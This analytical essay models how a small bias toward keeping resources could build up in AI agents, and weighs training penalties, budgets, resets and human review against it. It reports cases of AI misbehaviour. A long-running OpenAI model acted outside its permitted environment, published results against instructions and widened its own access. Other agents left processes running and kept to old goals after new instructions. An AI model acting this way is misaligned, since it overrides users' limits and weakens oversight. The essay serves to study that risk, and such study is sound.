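In the tests with a switch of goals, the 20 runs were also not fully independent, because they all continued from a single recording of the agent's profit phase. Anything unusual in that recording would have carried over to every run, which makes the recording a shared cause in the sense used above.

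The scoring would make a small bias hard to find, because it counted drift away from the goal as positive and drift in the other direction as zero. With two unbiased server agents making 400 choices each, this rule would give an average score of about 0.014 from luck alone. That hardly matters beside 0.93, but it is most of the server agent's 0.02.

Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure, but Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that many still drift when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

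### A hundred experiments in a row

The bandit and trading agents worked in simulations. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks on real research, designing a neural network to recognise images. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, each testing a single change. If the new design beat the best one so far, the "champion", the agent kept the change. Otherwise it undid the change and tried something else.

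The search narrowed quickly. The first change the agent kept accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points of accuracy it eventually gained on the first set of images. In a later stretch of 29 experiments, six succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points. In the later phases, every proposal extended the current best design, and the agent never returned to a design it had abandoned.

Near the end, the agent found a champion that improved accuracy by 0.26 points, then tried five small variations on it in a row, all of which failed. Its notes from this stretch include the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small variation. Only the sequence looks odd, since each experiment was defensible when the agent chose it.

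Safdar and Saadeldin ask how much of this came from the agent and how much from the workflow they had imposed. A rule that keeps improvements and undoes every other change is a form of hill-climbing, in which a search moves only to a better neighbouring point. Any agent that follows the rule will build on the best version so far, whatever it would otherwise prefer. They also point out that the same agent behaved differently when its circumstances changed. After they gave it access to research papers and permitted broader changes to the code, the share of experiments that altered code rose from 5% to 76%.

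They attribute other habits to the agent itself. After a bold idea failed, it made cautious proposals for several turns, although the rules allowed another bold one. It also kept returning to a small set of well-known papers. They conclude that the workflow explains most of the narrowing and the agent's own tendencies explain the rest.

This division is a judgment based on one run. Safdar and Saadeldin changed the agent's tools and instructions at the same time, and they say they didn't run a controlled comparison. A better test would put several agents, including one that picked its next change at random, through the same workflow and then through one that allowed them to go back.

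The random agent would supply the reference rate. The rule about champions would make it build on the current champion every time too, so doing this can't count as a bias of the language model. Caution after a failure could count, because a random agent wouldn't show it.

A similar workflow could fill a server with spare volumes even if the agent had no bias. Suppose an agent proposes adding a volume half the time and deleting one half the time, and the software undoes any change that makes a test fail. Adding a volume never makes a test fail, but deleting one does 4% of the time. After 10,000 proposals, on a server with plenty of volumes to delete, the agent will have added 5,000 and deleted 4,800. The server agent's bias of 0.02 would also leave 200 extra volumes over 10,000 near-ties, but the 200 in this example belong in the reference rate.

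## When holdings level off and when they keep growing

Most of the totals so far assume that the agent never gives up a volume once it has kept it. A working agent also releases old holdings, and some holdings help it gain more. A simple model follows both effects from one task to the next:

next holdings = (1 + r − λ) × holdings + a

The agent's intake, a, is the number of units it gains from near-ties during a task. λ is the share of its holdings that it releases per task, and r is the growth that the holdings themselves make possible, also as a share of holdings. (Earlier formulas used r for the reference rate instead.) No study found so far measures λ or r for a working agent, so the values below are invented and the results are calculated from them.

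Holdings stop changing when the agent releases as much as it gains, so that λ × holdings = r × holdings + a. This gives:

ceiling = a / (λ − r)

The server agent takes in 208 volumes per task, and an agent with no bias takes in 200. If both release a tenth of their volumes per task and r is zero, the ceilings are 2,080 and 2,000. An agent that starts with nothing reaches 90% of its ceiling in about 22 tasks. The bias still affects every later choice, but the server agent's excess over the unbiased agent stays at about 80 volumes. If r is 0.05, the ceilings double to 4,160 and 4,000, and the biased agent still holds 4% more.

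If r is larger than λ, holdings grow without limit. When r exceeds λ by 0.02, they eventually double about every 35 tasks, with or without the bias. After 350 tasks the biased agent would have about 10.6 million units and the unbiased one 10.2 million. That difference of about 400,000 units is equivalent to a head start of two tasks, so if an owner removed the bias, holdings would reach any given size only two tasks later.

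### A bias in what the agent releases

Whether to delete an old volume can be a near-tie too. An agent might have a λ of 0.10 because it reconsiders a fifth of its volumes during each task and deletes half of those. If it leans towards keeping old volumes by the same two points as new ones, it deletes 48% of them, and λ falls to 0.096. The ceilings are then:

| Growth (r) | No bias | Bias in intake only | Bias in intake and release |
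|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,080 | 2,167 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 4,160 | 4,522 |
| 0.09 | 20,000 | 20,800 | 34,667 |

The reluctance to release matters more as r approaches λ, because the ceiling depends on the small difference between them. At an r of 0.098 it changes the outcome in kind. Suppose the units are rented servers, and every 1,000 of them earn enough during a task to rent 98 more. With intake fixed at 200, an agent that gives back 10% of its servers per task levels off at 100,000. An agent that gives back 9.6% never levels off, although the two are hard to tell apart for a long time:

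| Tasks | Servers held, λ = 0.100 | Servers held, λ = 0.096 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18,000 | 22,000 |
| 350 | 50,000 | 101,000 |
| 1,000 | 86,000 | 637,000 |

In the model, a bias this small determines whether the total levels off or grows without limit only if r lies between 0.096 and 0.100. It would be quite a coincidence for r to fall in that range. A company might unintentionally put r there by telling its agents to spend less and less effort on cleaning up until the total only just held steady, but this is conjecture.

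### Resources that bring in more resources

Idle storage doesn't produce more storage, so its r is zero. Money can have a positive r if the agent is allowed to invest it or spend it on work that pays. Computing power can too, because a spare machine can run another copy of the agent. But that copy needs something useful to do. If the queue of tasks is fixed, the extra machine just finishes it sooner.

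Access may be the most worrying case, since one password can open a system that stores others. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three programs that let a model run commands on a person's computer: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Under all three, a process could read the environment variables of the same user's other processes, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include passwords and keys. When the researchers asked the agent to read such a secret, it printed the secret in all five runs with Codex CLI and four of five with Claude Code, but masked it every time with Gemini CLI. Because the agents were following a request, the experiment shows that they have this access but gives little evidence about whether they would go looking for secrets on their own.

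Running processes fall in between. A process that writes logs uses more storage every day, though processes don't multiply by themselves. If an agent left one such process running after each task, and each process wrote a megabyte during every later task, the logs would fill about 500 gigabytes after 1,000 tasks, compared with about one gigabyte for a single process.

Growth can't continue at a constant rate if the supply is finite, and just above the threshold, this limit keeps holdings fairly small. Suppose a company has 10,000 passwords, and r falls in proportion to the share that the agent already holds. If r starts at 0.098 and λ is 0.096, the simple model would predict endless growth. With the limited supply, and leaving intake aside, growth stops at about 204 passwords, when r has fallen to 0.096.

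### Upkeep, usefulness and supply

Keeping things usually has some drawback. If training penalizes that drawback, even a small penalty can cancel a small bias. By the formula for trained choices, a penalty of 0.08β lowers the server agent's chance of keeping things from 52% to 50%. A penalty of β lowers it to 28%, so the choice is no longer a near-tie.

A fixed price per volume makes the agent keep fewer volumes from the start, but the 2,000th costs the same as the first. Burdens that grow with the total limit accumulation more strongly. Processes compete for the same processor, for instance, so each new one slows the rest. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, described this in the bug report *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. The agent had not responded to the growing load, and leftover processes took nearly all the remaining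 processor time until the user shut them down by hand.

A hard limit on capacity may also do damage when an agent reaches it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave agents email, chat accounts and access to files. One researcher, who did not own the agents, asked two of them to remember every conversation, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. After about ten emails, the mail server stopped working, and the agents hadn't warned the owner that it was filling up.

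Spare resources also become less useful as they accumulate. The first spare volume might save a task, but the thousandth almost certainly won't. An agent that keeps volumes for instrumental reasons should therefore stop at some point, while an agent with an intrinsic bias toward keeping them has no such reason to stop.

Near-ties can also run out. Suppose a company with 10,000 spare volumes creates no new ones, and the agent reconsiders every remaining volume during each task. Deletion is permanent, so the agent has fewer volumes to decide on each time. After ten tasks, the biased agent has about 14 volumes left and the unbiased one about 10. The bias has raised the total by nearly half, but four extra volumes would hardly matter to an administrator.

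### A limit from training

The training penalty described earlier might also limit the excess. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent and a reference policy, usually the model as it was after learning from worked examples, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Suppose training keeps the total divergence over a run to at most K nats. A limit on the excess follows:

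1. If the agent's chance of keeping a volume differs from the reference policy's by d, the choice adds at least 2d² nats. (Earlier this appeared as an approximation for even choices. As a minimum, it holds at any rate.)
2. The total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out. The squares of d therefore add up to at most K/2.
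3. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the d's is largest when they are all equal, at √(K/2n) each. Multiplying by n choices gives:

excess ≤ √(nK/2)

With 10,000 near-ties and a K of 8 nats, the limit is 200 volumes, which is exactly the server agent's average excess. The limit and the spread from luck both grow with the square root of n, so for a K of 8, the average excess can never be more than four standard deviations, however long the run.

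In practice this limit is much weaker than it looks, because training applies the penalty to each attempt at a task, but an agent may then work through thousands of tasks. The server agent diverges by only 0.32 nats per task from a reference policy that keeps half its volumes. If training allows that much per task, K grows in proportion to n, and so does the permitted excess. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token for a related reason.

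The formula also assumes that the reference policy makes each choice independently. Suppose the policy instead picks "keep" or "delete" at random for the first volume and repeats that choice for the whole run. An agent that always starts with "keep" and then follows the policy departs from it only once. That departure measures 0.69 nats and adds 5,000 volumes over 10,000 choices, whereas the formula would allow only 59.

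Something similar happened when Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive replies from a simulated student. They capped the total divergence at 20 nats per conversation. The model used much of that early on, moving the conversation into an exchange of empty messages, which earned a middling reward. Continuing the exchange then added very little divergence. In longer conversations with the same cap, the share of empty messages went up.

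Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising differences in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. For the server agent, a server crowded with volumes would itself count as a departure. Their method worked better than the usual penalty in every environment they tried. But *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a penalty of this type in four small simulated worlds. In many cases, no strength of penalty favoured the intended behaviour over both cheating and leaving the agent unchanged.

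A more basic problem arises if the reference policy already has the bias. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) also derives that training with this penalty doesn't correct the bias when the rewards are equal. The server agent would then have a K of zero and still gain eight extra volumes per task, because the bound limits how far the agent moves from the reference policy, while excess holdings are measured against an indifferent agent.

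Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. Even if a model is close to the people it imitates and an agent is close to the model, the divergence between the agent and the people can be infinite. For example, careful administrators might never keep a password they don't need, but a model trained on their records might keep 0.1% of unneeded passwords because the records don't rule out that the administrators sometimes do this. An agent identical to the model would collect about ten passwords over 10,000 such choices.

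Developers may also replace the reference policy during training. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA replaced it several times with a recent copy of the model because the penalty had begun to hold back progress. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that replacing the reference policy works better than weakening the penalty, so the practice could well spread. After each replacement, small differences in reward can shift the model's choices further. If each round of training reaches the ideal outcome, a reward difference of 0.01β moves a 50–50 choice by a quarter of a percentage point after one round and by two points after eight.

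The NVIDIA researchers set β at 0.0001, in training where a correct mathematical answer earned a reward of 1. If training reached its ideal outcome, a reward difference of eight millionths would produce the server agent's whole bias. Real training stops far short of that, but a penalty this small does little to limit K.

### What agents leave behind

The ceiling depends largely on λ, and agents often clean up badly. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of model and software 12 repair jobs on servers and databases, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up. All the cleanup checks came from two of the jobs, so the percentage may not hold more widely. Still, every combination failed to clean up at least once, including those with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

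A preference for resources is an unlikely explanation. On one of the two jobs, agents passed only 1 of 54 cleanup checks because they left behind a marker showing that the incident was still open, which is useless as a resource. Gao and colleagues found that agents typically stopped when they saw a sign of success and didn't check what remained to be done, which is ordinary neglect.

In other cases the agent tries to release something and the software fails. Li, Huang and colleagues ran the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, in their three programs. Claude Code's command for stopping a task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the process, and Gemini CLI had no command for stopping it. Because the model was the same in all three programs, its preferences can't explain the difference in what remained. The Antigravity user also saw the same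 leftover processes with three different models.

Reports of this kind of fault are common. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 issues filed about six agent systems and lists leftover "zombie" processes among the recurring problems. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026), a blog post, relays a report of 1,319 zombie processes and 1,537 orphaned ones on one computer. According to another user's report, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, helper processes piled up with each new conversation until memory ran out, so λ was effectively zero. In a stress test described in *Sandman* (2026), at least 4,181 surplus pods (small groups of containers, the isolated environments in which programs run) remained near the end of a job. The management software had created these pods, and no agent had chosen to keep them.

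Agents also err both by keeping too much and by deleting too much. *RepoClean* (2026) tested whether coding agents could remove obsolete code when told to. In one task, DeepSeek kept an obsolete function and added a companion to it. In another, Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed. All seven models broke something that had worked before.

*Agents of Chaos* describes the closest example of an agent favouring resources. Someone asked an agent to record the time of its last check in a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. The agent started two background scripts that would run forever and said the setup was complete. When the person asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running. But the scripts did serve the request, so the agent first used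 resources as a means to the task and then neglected to free them.

Neglect is therefore enough to explain these cases, and it may also explain why the trading agents failed to sell their old stocks. But none of the studies could rule out a bias of two percentage points, because none compared its agents with an indifferent one. Evidence is also scarce because some benchmarks don't document what happens to leftover resources. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) notes that the sources for one benchmark allow background processes but don't specify what happens to those still running after a task.

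Neglect can increase the effect of a real bias. If the server agent forgot most of its old volumes and released only 1% per task, its holdings would level off at 20,800 volumes, compared with 20,000 for an equally forgetful agent with no bias. The excess would be 800 volumes instead of 80, although the bias in each choice would be the same.

An agent that forgets to release resources is easier to fix than one that prefers to keep them. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two agents that kept running for 941 and 1,461 seconds because a command they had started was waiting for input. The developers changed the software to end such commands when the agent finishes. *TestJack* (2026), which uses agents to audit coding benchmarks, relies on instructions in the prompt instead. The agent must label every container it creates and, after each trial, remove them all along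 with any storage volumes. It must also keep a shared image (a template for containers) that the next trial might reuse, so it still has to judge what could be useful later.

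## Task resets and human oversight

Even an agent that never deletes anything will hold little if resets or people keep removing what it has.

### What a reset clears

A full reset clears four things, but many resets clear only one or two of them:

| What | Example for the server agent | Who or what clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The record of tonight's commands | Software that starts a new session |
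| Stored memory | A note that backups need spare disks | Whoever edits or deletes the notes |
| Working environment | 208 volumes on a test server | Software that rebuilds the server |
| Outside holdings | A password for another system | The owner of that system |

After a full reset, the server agent starts again with nothing, so its average excess never exceeds the eight volumes it gains in one task. But the bias is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and resets don't change those. In the next task, the agent again keeps 52% of the volumes it finds. Over 1,000 tasks, it would keep a total of 8,000 extra volumes, and the resets would remove all of them.

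Suppose instead that a share c of the excess survives each reset. The earlier formula for the ceiling applies whoever does the removing, so the excess at the end of a task levels off at:

excess = 8 / (1 − c)

This gives about 11 volumes if a quarter survives and 80 if nine tenths do.

Some resources can carry over from task to task while others don't. Suppose one of the eight extra items in each task is a password and the other seven are volumes. The reset rebuilds the server, which removes the volumes, but nobody cancels the passwords. At the end of the 100th task, the agent has seven extra volumes and 100 extra passwords. If the reset also wiped every copy of the passwords the agent had made, the agent could no longer use them, but they would still work for anyone else who had one.

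Clearing only the context window removes the record of earlier choices, so the agent can't copy them, but it also removes the explanation for any extra volumes the agent has already created. An agent that makes 25 independent choices and then repeats its more frequent one gains an average of about 30 extra volumes per task, as calculated earlier. If the software cleared the context after every 25 choices, the agent would never start repeating itself, and the average would fall back to eight. But the agent would then find dozens of volumes on the server without knowing why they were there. Many human administrators would leave such volumes alone, and a model might do the same, though this is conjecture.

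### Notes that outlive the task

Many agents store notes about their users and read them in later sessions. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a person's private life affect how a model sets up a tool for professional work. In one of their 105 scenarios, the model must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue, and its notes mention that the user skims novels.

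The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse from what the same model chose without notes. Across the eight models they tested, this share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased notes and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes about everyday life.

These are worst-case figures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective attempt. They say the results measure how susceptible models are and shouldn't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. Some of the notes also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 effect was still 18 percentage points, about nine times the server agent's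 bias.

The notes described five traits: impatience, thrift, minimalism, tolerance of risk and dislike of supervision. None described a tendency to hoard, and some would have reduced an agent's holdings. Notes about thrift pushed models towards cheaper services and fewer retries. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 degraded 92% of the important settings, compared with 2% with neutral notes. Notes about independent-minded users led models to remove approval steps, which weakens oversight without adding resources.

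If a note about a thrifty user lowered the share of volumes the server agent keeps from 52% to 47%, the agent would keep 188 of the 400, 12 fewer than an indifferent agent. A note about a user whose garage is full of old furniture might raise the share to 57%, or 228 volumes, 28 more than an indifferent agent. No study found so far tests the second kind of note. Either effect would recur in every task until someone removed the note.

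In the scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro degraded 88% of settings when only a quarter of its notes were biased, almost as many as when all of them were. GPT-5.4 changed more gradually, reaching 31%. Dabas and colleagues also tested three widely used memory programs, which often dropped the personal context and stored preferences as general rules. An administrator's passing complaint about a deleted disk could become a standing instruction this way.

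Erasing the notes would remove the effect, but also everything useful in them. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral notes. A filter run by a small model removed every biased note from the benchmark, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant notes and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

Each scenario involved a single use of one tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect builds up during a long run.

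### Taking over another agent's record

Companies may also pass work from one agent to another without clearing anything. Menon and colleagues tested this with an updated version of the trading simulation in which agents had failed to sell old stocks. They scored drift from 0 (the whole budget was in stocks that suited the assigned goal) to 1 (the whole budget was in stocks that did not).

On their own, the newer models resisted pressure to abandon profit for the environment, with drift scores of almost exactly zero over 30 steps. The researchers then had the older GPT-4o mini play the first 30 steps, in which it drifted, and had each newer model continue from its record for ten more. Over ten runs per model, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal when they reasoned before acting, but struggled to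 return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

In another test, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o mini ran for those steps and ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its score to zero within ten steps. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, although their instructions explicitly covered stocks they already held. A new server agent could likewise stop adding volumes but leave its predecessor's 208 in place.

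New instructions don't always override the record of an agent's earlier actions. When researchers changed a model's instructions halfway through its own run, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An administrator who starts telling an agent to delete spare volumes may therefore also need to clear its context.

The handover effect varied with the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients in a queue, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over. The trading evidence is also limited, because every run in the first handover test continued from the same GPT-4o mini recording. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested.

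### Limits on actions and limits on totals

A common safeguard is to require approval for any large action. Suppose the server agent needs permission to keep more than ten volumes in a single action. It decides on one volume at a time, so it can keep all 208 without asking. Requiring permission for every volume would prevent this, but someone would then have to answer 208 requests per task.

If a rule allows up to L units per action, it allows nL units over n actions. With a limit of ten and 400 actions, that is 4,000 volumes. A cumulative budget restricts the running total instead:

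units gained − units released ≤ B

The agent can't get around this limit by acquiring units one at a time, but it can make room by releasing resources it already holds. If the budget ignored releases, an agent that returned every volume would use up as much of it as one that kept them all.

A budget caps holdings whether or not they come from a bias. With a budget of 1,000 volumes and no releases, the server agent reaches the limit during its fifth task, and an indifferent agent reaches it at about the end of the same task. From then on both hold 1,000 volumes, so the server agent no longer holds more than the indifferent one, even though it is still biased.

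A budget can also reveal a bias toward resources that an indifferent agent rarely takes. In the earlier password example, the indifferent agent's rate is 0.1% and the biased agent's is 2.1%. With a budget of 20, the indifferent agent has less than a 0.2% chance of exceeding it in 10,000 choices, while the biased agent exceeds it after about 1,000.

The count of an agent's passwords has to carry over when a session resets. If each session starts a new count but the passwords from earlier sessions still work, the agent can gain another 20 every time. Separate budgets for separate agents create the same problem, because 50 agents with 15 passwords each would hold 750 between them while each stayed within its limit.

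### Attainable utility preservation

A budget requires someone to decide which resources count. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) tries to avoid this by measuring how much an action changes what the agent is able to do. Alex Turner, whose argument about training appeared earlier, introduced the method with two colleagues in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses some auxiliary goals and subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

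adjusted reward = reward − w × penalty / scale

penalty = sum of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals. "Ability" is the total reward the agent could collect if it pursued that goal from then on, and w sets how cautious the agent should be. For example, an agent might either shove a box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or walk a little further around it. Shoving the box rules out every goal that involves moving it later, so the penalty favours the longer path.

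According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the method works even when the auxiliary goals are random and carry no information about what the designer wants. Turner told the podcast AXRP that in later work a single random goal was enough, even in fairly large simulated environments. He explained informally that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to be correlated, since an agent that dies can't pursue any goal and a faster one can pursue most goals better.

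Because the penalties add up, an agent can't avoid them by splitting a large gain into small ones. Suppose each rented server raises the agent's measured ability by one unit, and the penalty is 0.01 reward per unit. Renting 400 servers one at a time then reduces the reward by 4, the same as renting them all at once. If the designer instead ignored changes of less than five units, the 400 separate rentals would carry no penalty.

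But the original method can encourage an agent to keep spare storage, because it penalises losses of ability as well as gains and never penalises doing nothing. A volume stays in place until someone deletes it, so keeping it incurs no penalty, while deleting it may. By the earlier formula for trained choices, a penalty of 0.08β on deletion would raise the server agent's rate of keeping volumes from 52% to 54%, doubling its bias. If the agent were choosing between renting a server and giving one back, the penalties would be about equal and the bias would stay the same.

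Penalising an agent only for gaining resources would discourage it from renting more, but not from keeping a storage volume it already has. To discourage that too, the penalty would need a different baseline. For example, it could compare the agent's choice with deleting whatever the task doesn't need, instead of with doing nothing.

The method also penalises a gain only once. At each step it compares acting with not acting from that point on, so servers the agent already has count as part of the starting point. An alternative method could compare the world with one in which the agent had never acted, which would keep penalising extra servers for as long as the agent held them. But this creates odd incentives. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase and then destroys it, because the vase would have broken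 without the agent.

Comparing step by step also has the odd result of penalizing an agent for preventing damage it set in motion. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with an example from another paper. An agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will now break a vase inside unless the agent closes the door. Doing nothing means letting the vase break, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. An agent that has started a process that will fill a disk would likewise be penalized for stopping it.

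The size of the penalty also depends on the scale it is divided by. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one natural option, which is the total ability the agent would have if it did nothing. If ability is proportional to the number of servers, one more server adds a penalty of w/10 when the agent has ten and w/1,000 when it has a thousand, so the penalty would be weakest for the agents that already have the most servers.

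The same paper lists more general limitations. The method requires computing how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose w, and doesn't guarantee how often the agent will cause unacceptable effects. That computation is manageable in a small simulated world but much harder for a language model on a company's servers. Turner has also become less hopeful about using such penalties on very capable AI. He expects that competition would push companies to allow their systems a little more impact each time, even if the method worked.

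### How often reviewers catch the excess

People can remove what a reset leaves behind, so the excess also depends on how often they look and how often they notice. Suppose someone reviews the server agent's holdings every ten tasks and has a one-in-four chance of finding and clearing the excess. A successful review comes after four attempts on average, or 40 tasks. With eight extra volumes per task and no releases in between, the reviewer finds:

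8 × 10 / 0.25 = 320 extra volumes

About one time in ten, the first eight reviews all fail and the excess reaches at least 720. Either reviewing every five tasks or doubling the chance that a review succeeds would halve the average to 160. If the agent itself released a tenth of its volumes per task, the average would be only about 71, because the excess could not exceed 80.

The assumption of a fixed one-in-four chance is least realistic for storage. After 40 tasks the agent would have 8,320 spare volumes, including the 8,000 that an indifferent agent would also have kept, and a reviewer would probably notice long before then. Passwords are easier to overlook, and at the reference rate of 0.1% the agent would have about 336 passwords after 40 tasks, of which 320 would be excess.

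No study found so far measures how often reviewers notice leftover resources. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the closest data, on the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a controlled study, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

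If reviewers noticed excess holdings as rarely as the testers noticed dangerous commands, the 320 would rise to about 590, or to 1,600 at the 5% rate. The comparison is rough because a spare volume looks much more harmless than a dangerous command. But reviewing holdings every ten tasks is less tedious than reviewing a stream of requests, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

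Anthropic used the study to argue for replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well in long sessions. The check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so it can catch a sudden large gain in access. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

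A check of this kind could increase the total storage held, because deleting a volume is destructive and keeping it isn't. If the check blocked 5% of the server agent's 192 deletions, the agent would end the task with about ten more volumes, which is more than its own bias adds. These volumes belong in the reference rate, but the company would still pay for them.

Users were much stricter about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. A single list at the end of each task, showing the number of volumes and their monthly cost, might therefore get more attention than hundreds of separate questions. Nobody seems to have tested this for storage.

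Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Experienced users also let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent but intervene only when something needs correcting.

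Supervising an agent by interrupting it depends on something looking wrong. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The other common reasons had even less to do with leftover resources. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so these users were mostly watching the agent as it worked. An administrator wouldn't do that with an agent that runs all night.

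Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Anthropic couldn't link these actions into sequences, so it couldn't have seen a steady accumulation of resources even if it had a record of every action.

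### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described what its staff saw when they began using a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its permitted environment. The company's existing evaluations hadn't captured this behaviour.

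In one incident, the model published results on a public website although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, and it paused access to the model.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of long sessions and added a trajectory-level monitor, which checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

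To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It gave no figures, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access.

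Like the judge in SysAdmin, this monitor would not flag the server agent's 208 volumes. To catch them, it would also need to check the agent's total holdings against a budget.

The actions that OpenAI's safeguards missed are closer to the small-bias argument than the incidents that led to the pause. In one, the model started a helper session with broader permissions than the job required. In another, it noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines under its owner's account without a good reason. It also tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. These may have been clumsy attempts to get work done, and in a third missed action the model tried to shut down every process it could on one machine, which is the opposite of gaining resources. But the first two extended the model's access slightly, and OpenAI considered each one minor. Its account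 doesn't mention tracking how such extensions add up. The second action also suggests a risk with resets, since an agent that loses a resource may look for a replacement.

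## What the drift would look like in logs

A reviewer would find no single mistake among the server agent's 208 volumes, so evidence of its bias has to come from counting choices in its log. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs (instructions, tools and settings), execution (each action and its result) and outputs (the final answer and its grade). They point out that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents. For example, one deleted database shows that an agent can delete databases. Detecting a bias of two percentage points requires many choices, because a single kept volume is almost no evidence of it.

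### What the log has to record

To count a bias, an auditor needs five facts about each choice:

| Fact | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The options | Keep or delete, with "keep" first | The auditor can't set a reference rate |
| The choice | Keep | There is nothing to count |
| The difference in resources | One volume, at $4 a month | A spare disk counts the same as an administrator's password |
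| What the task needed | No remaining job uses the volume | Necessary volumes look like evidence of bias |
| Any later release | Deleted 300 steps later | Temporary holdings look permanent |

Some existing log designs already record part of what an auditor would need to detect this drift. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a log meant to settle disputes about whose agent did something. Each record holds the goal, what the agent observed, the actions open to it, the probability of each action, the action it took and an identifier for the session. An auditor would have to add how the actions differ in the resources they would acquire, what resources the task needs and whether the agent later releases any.

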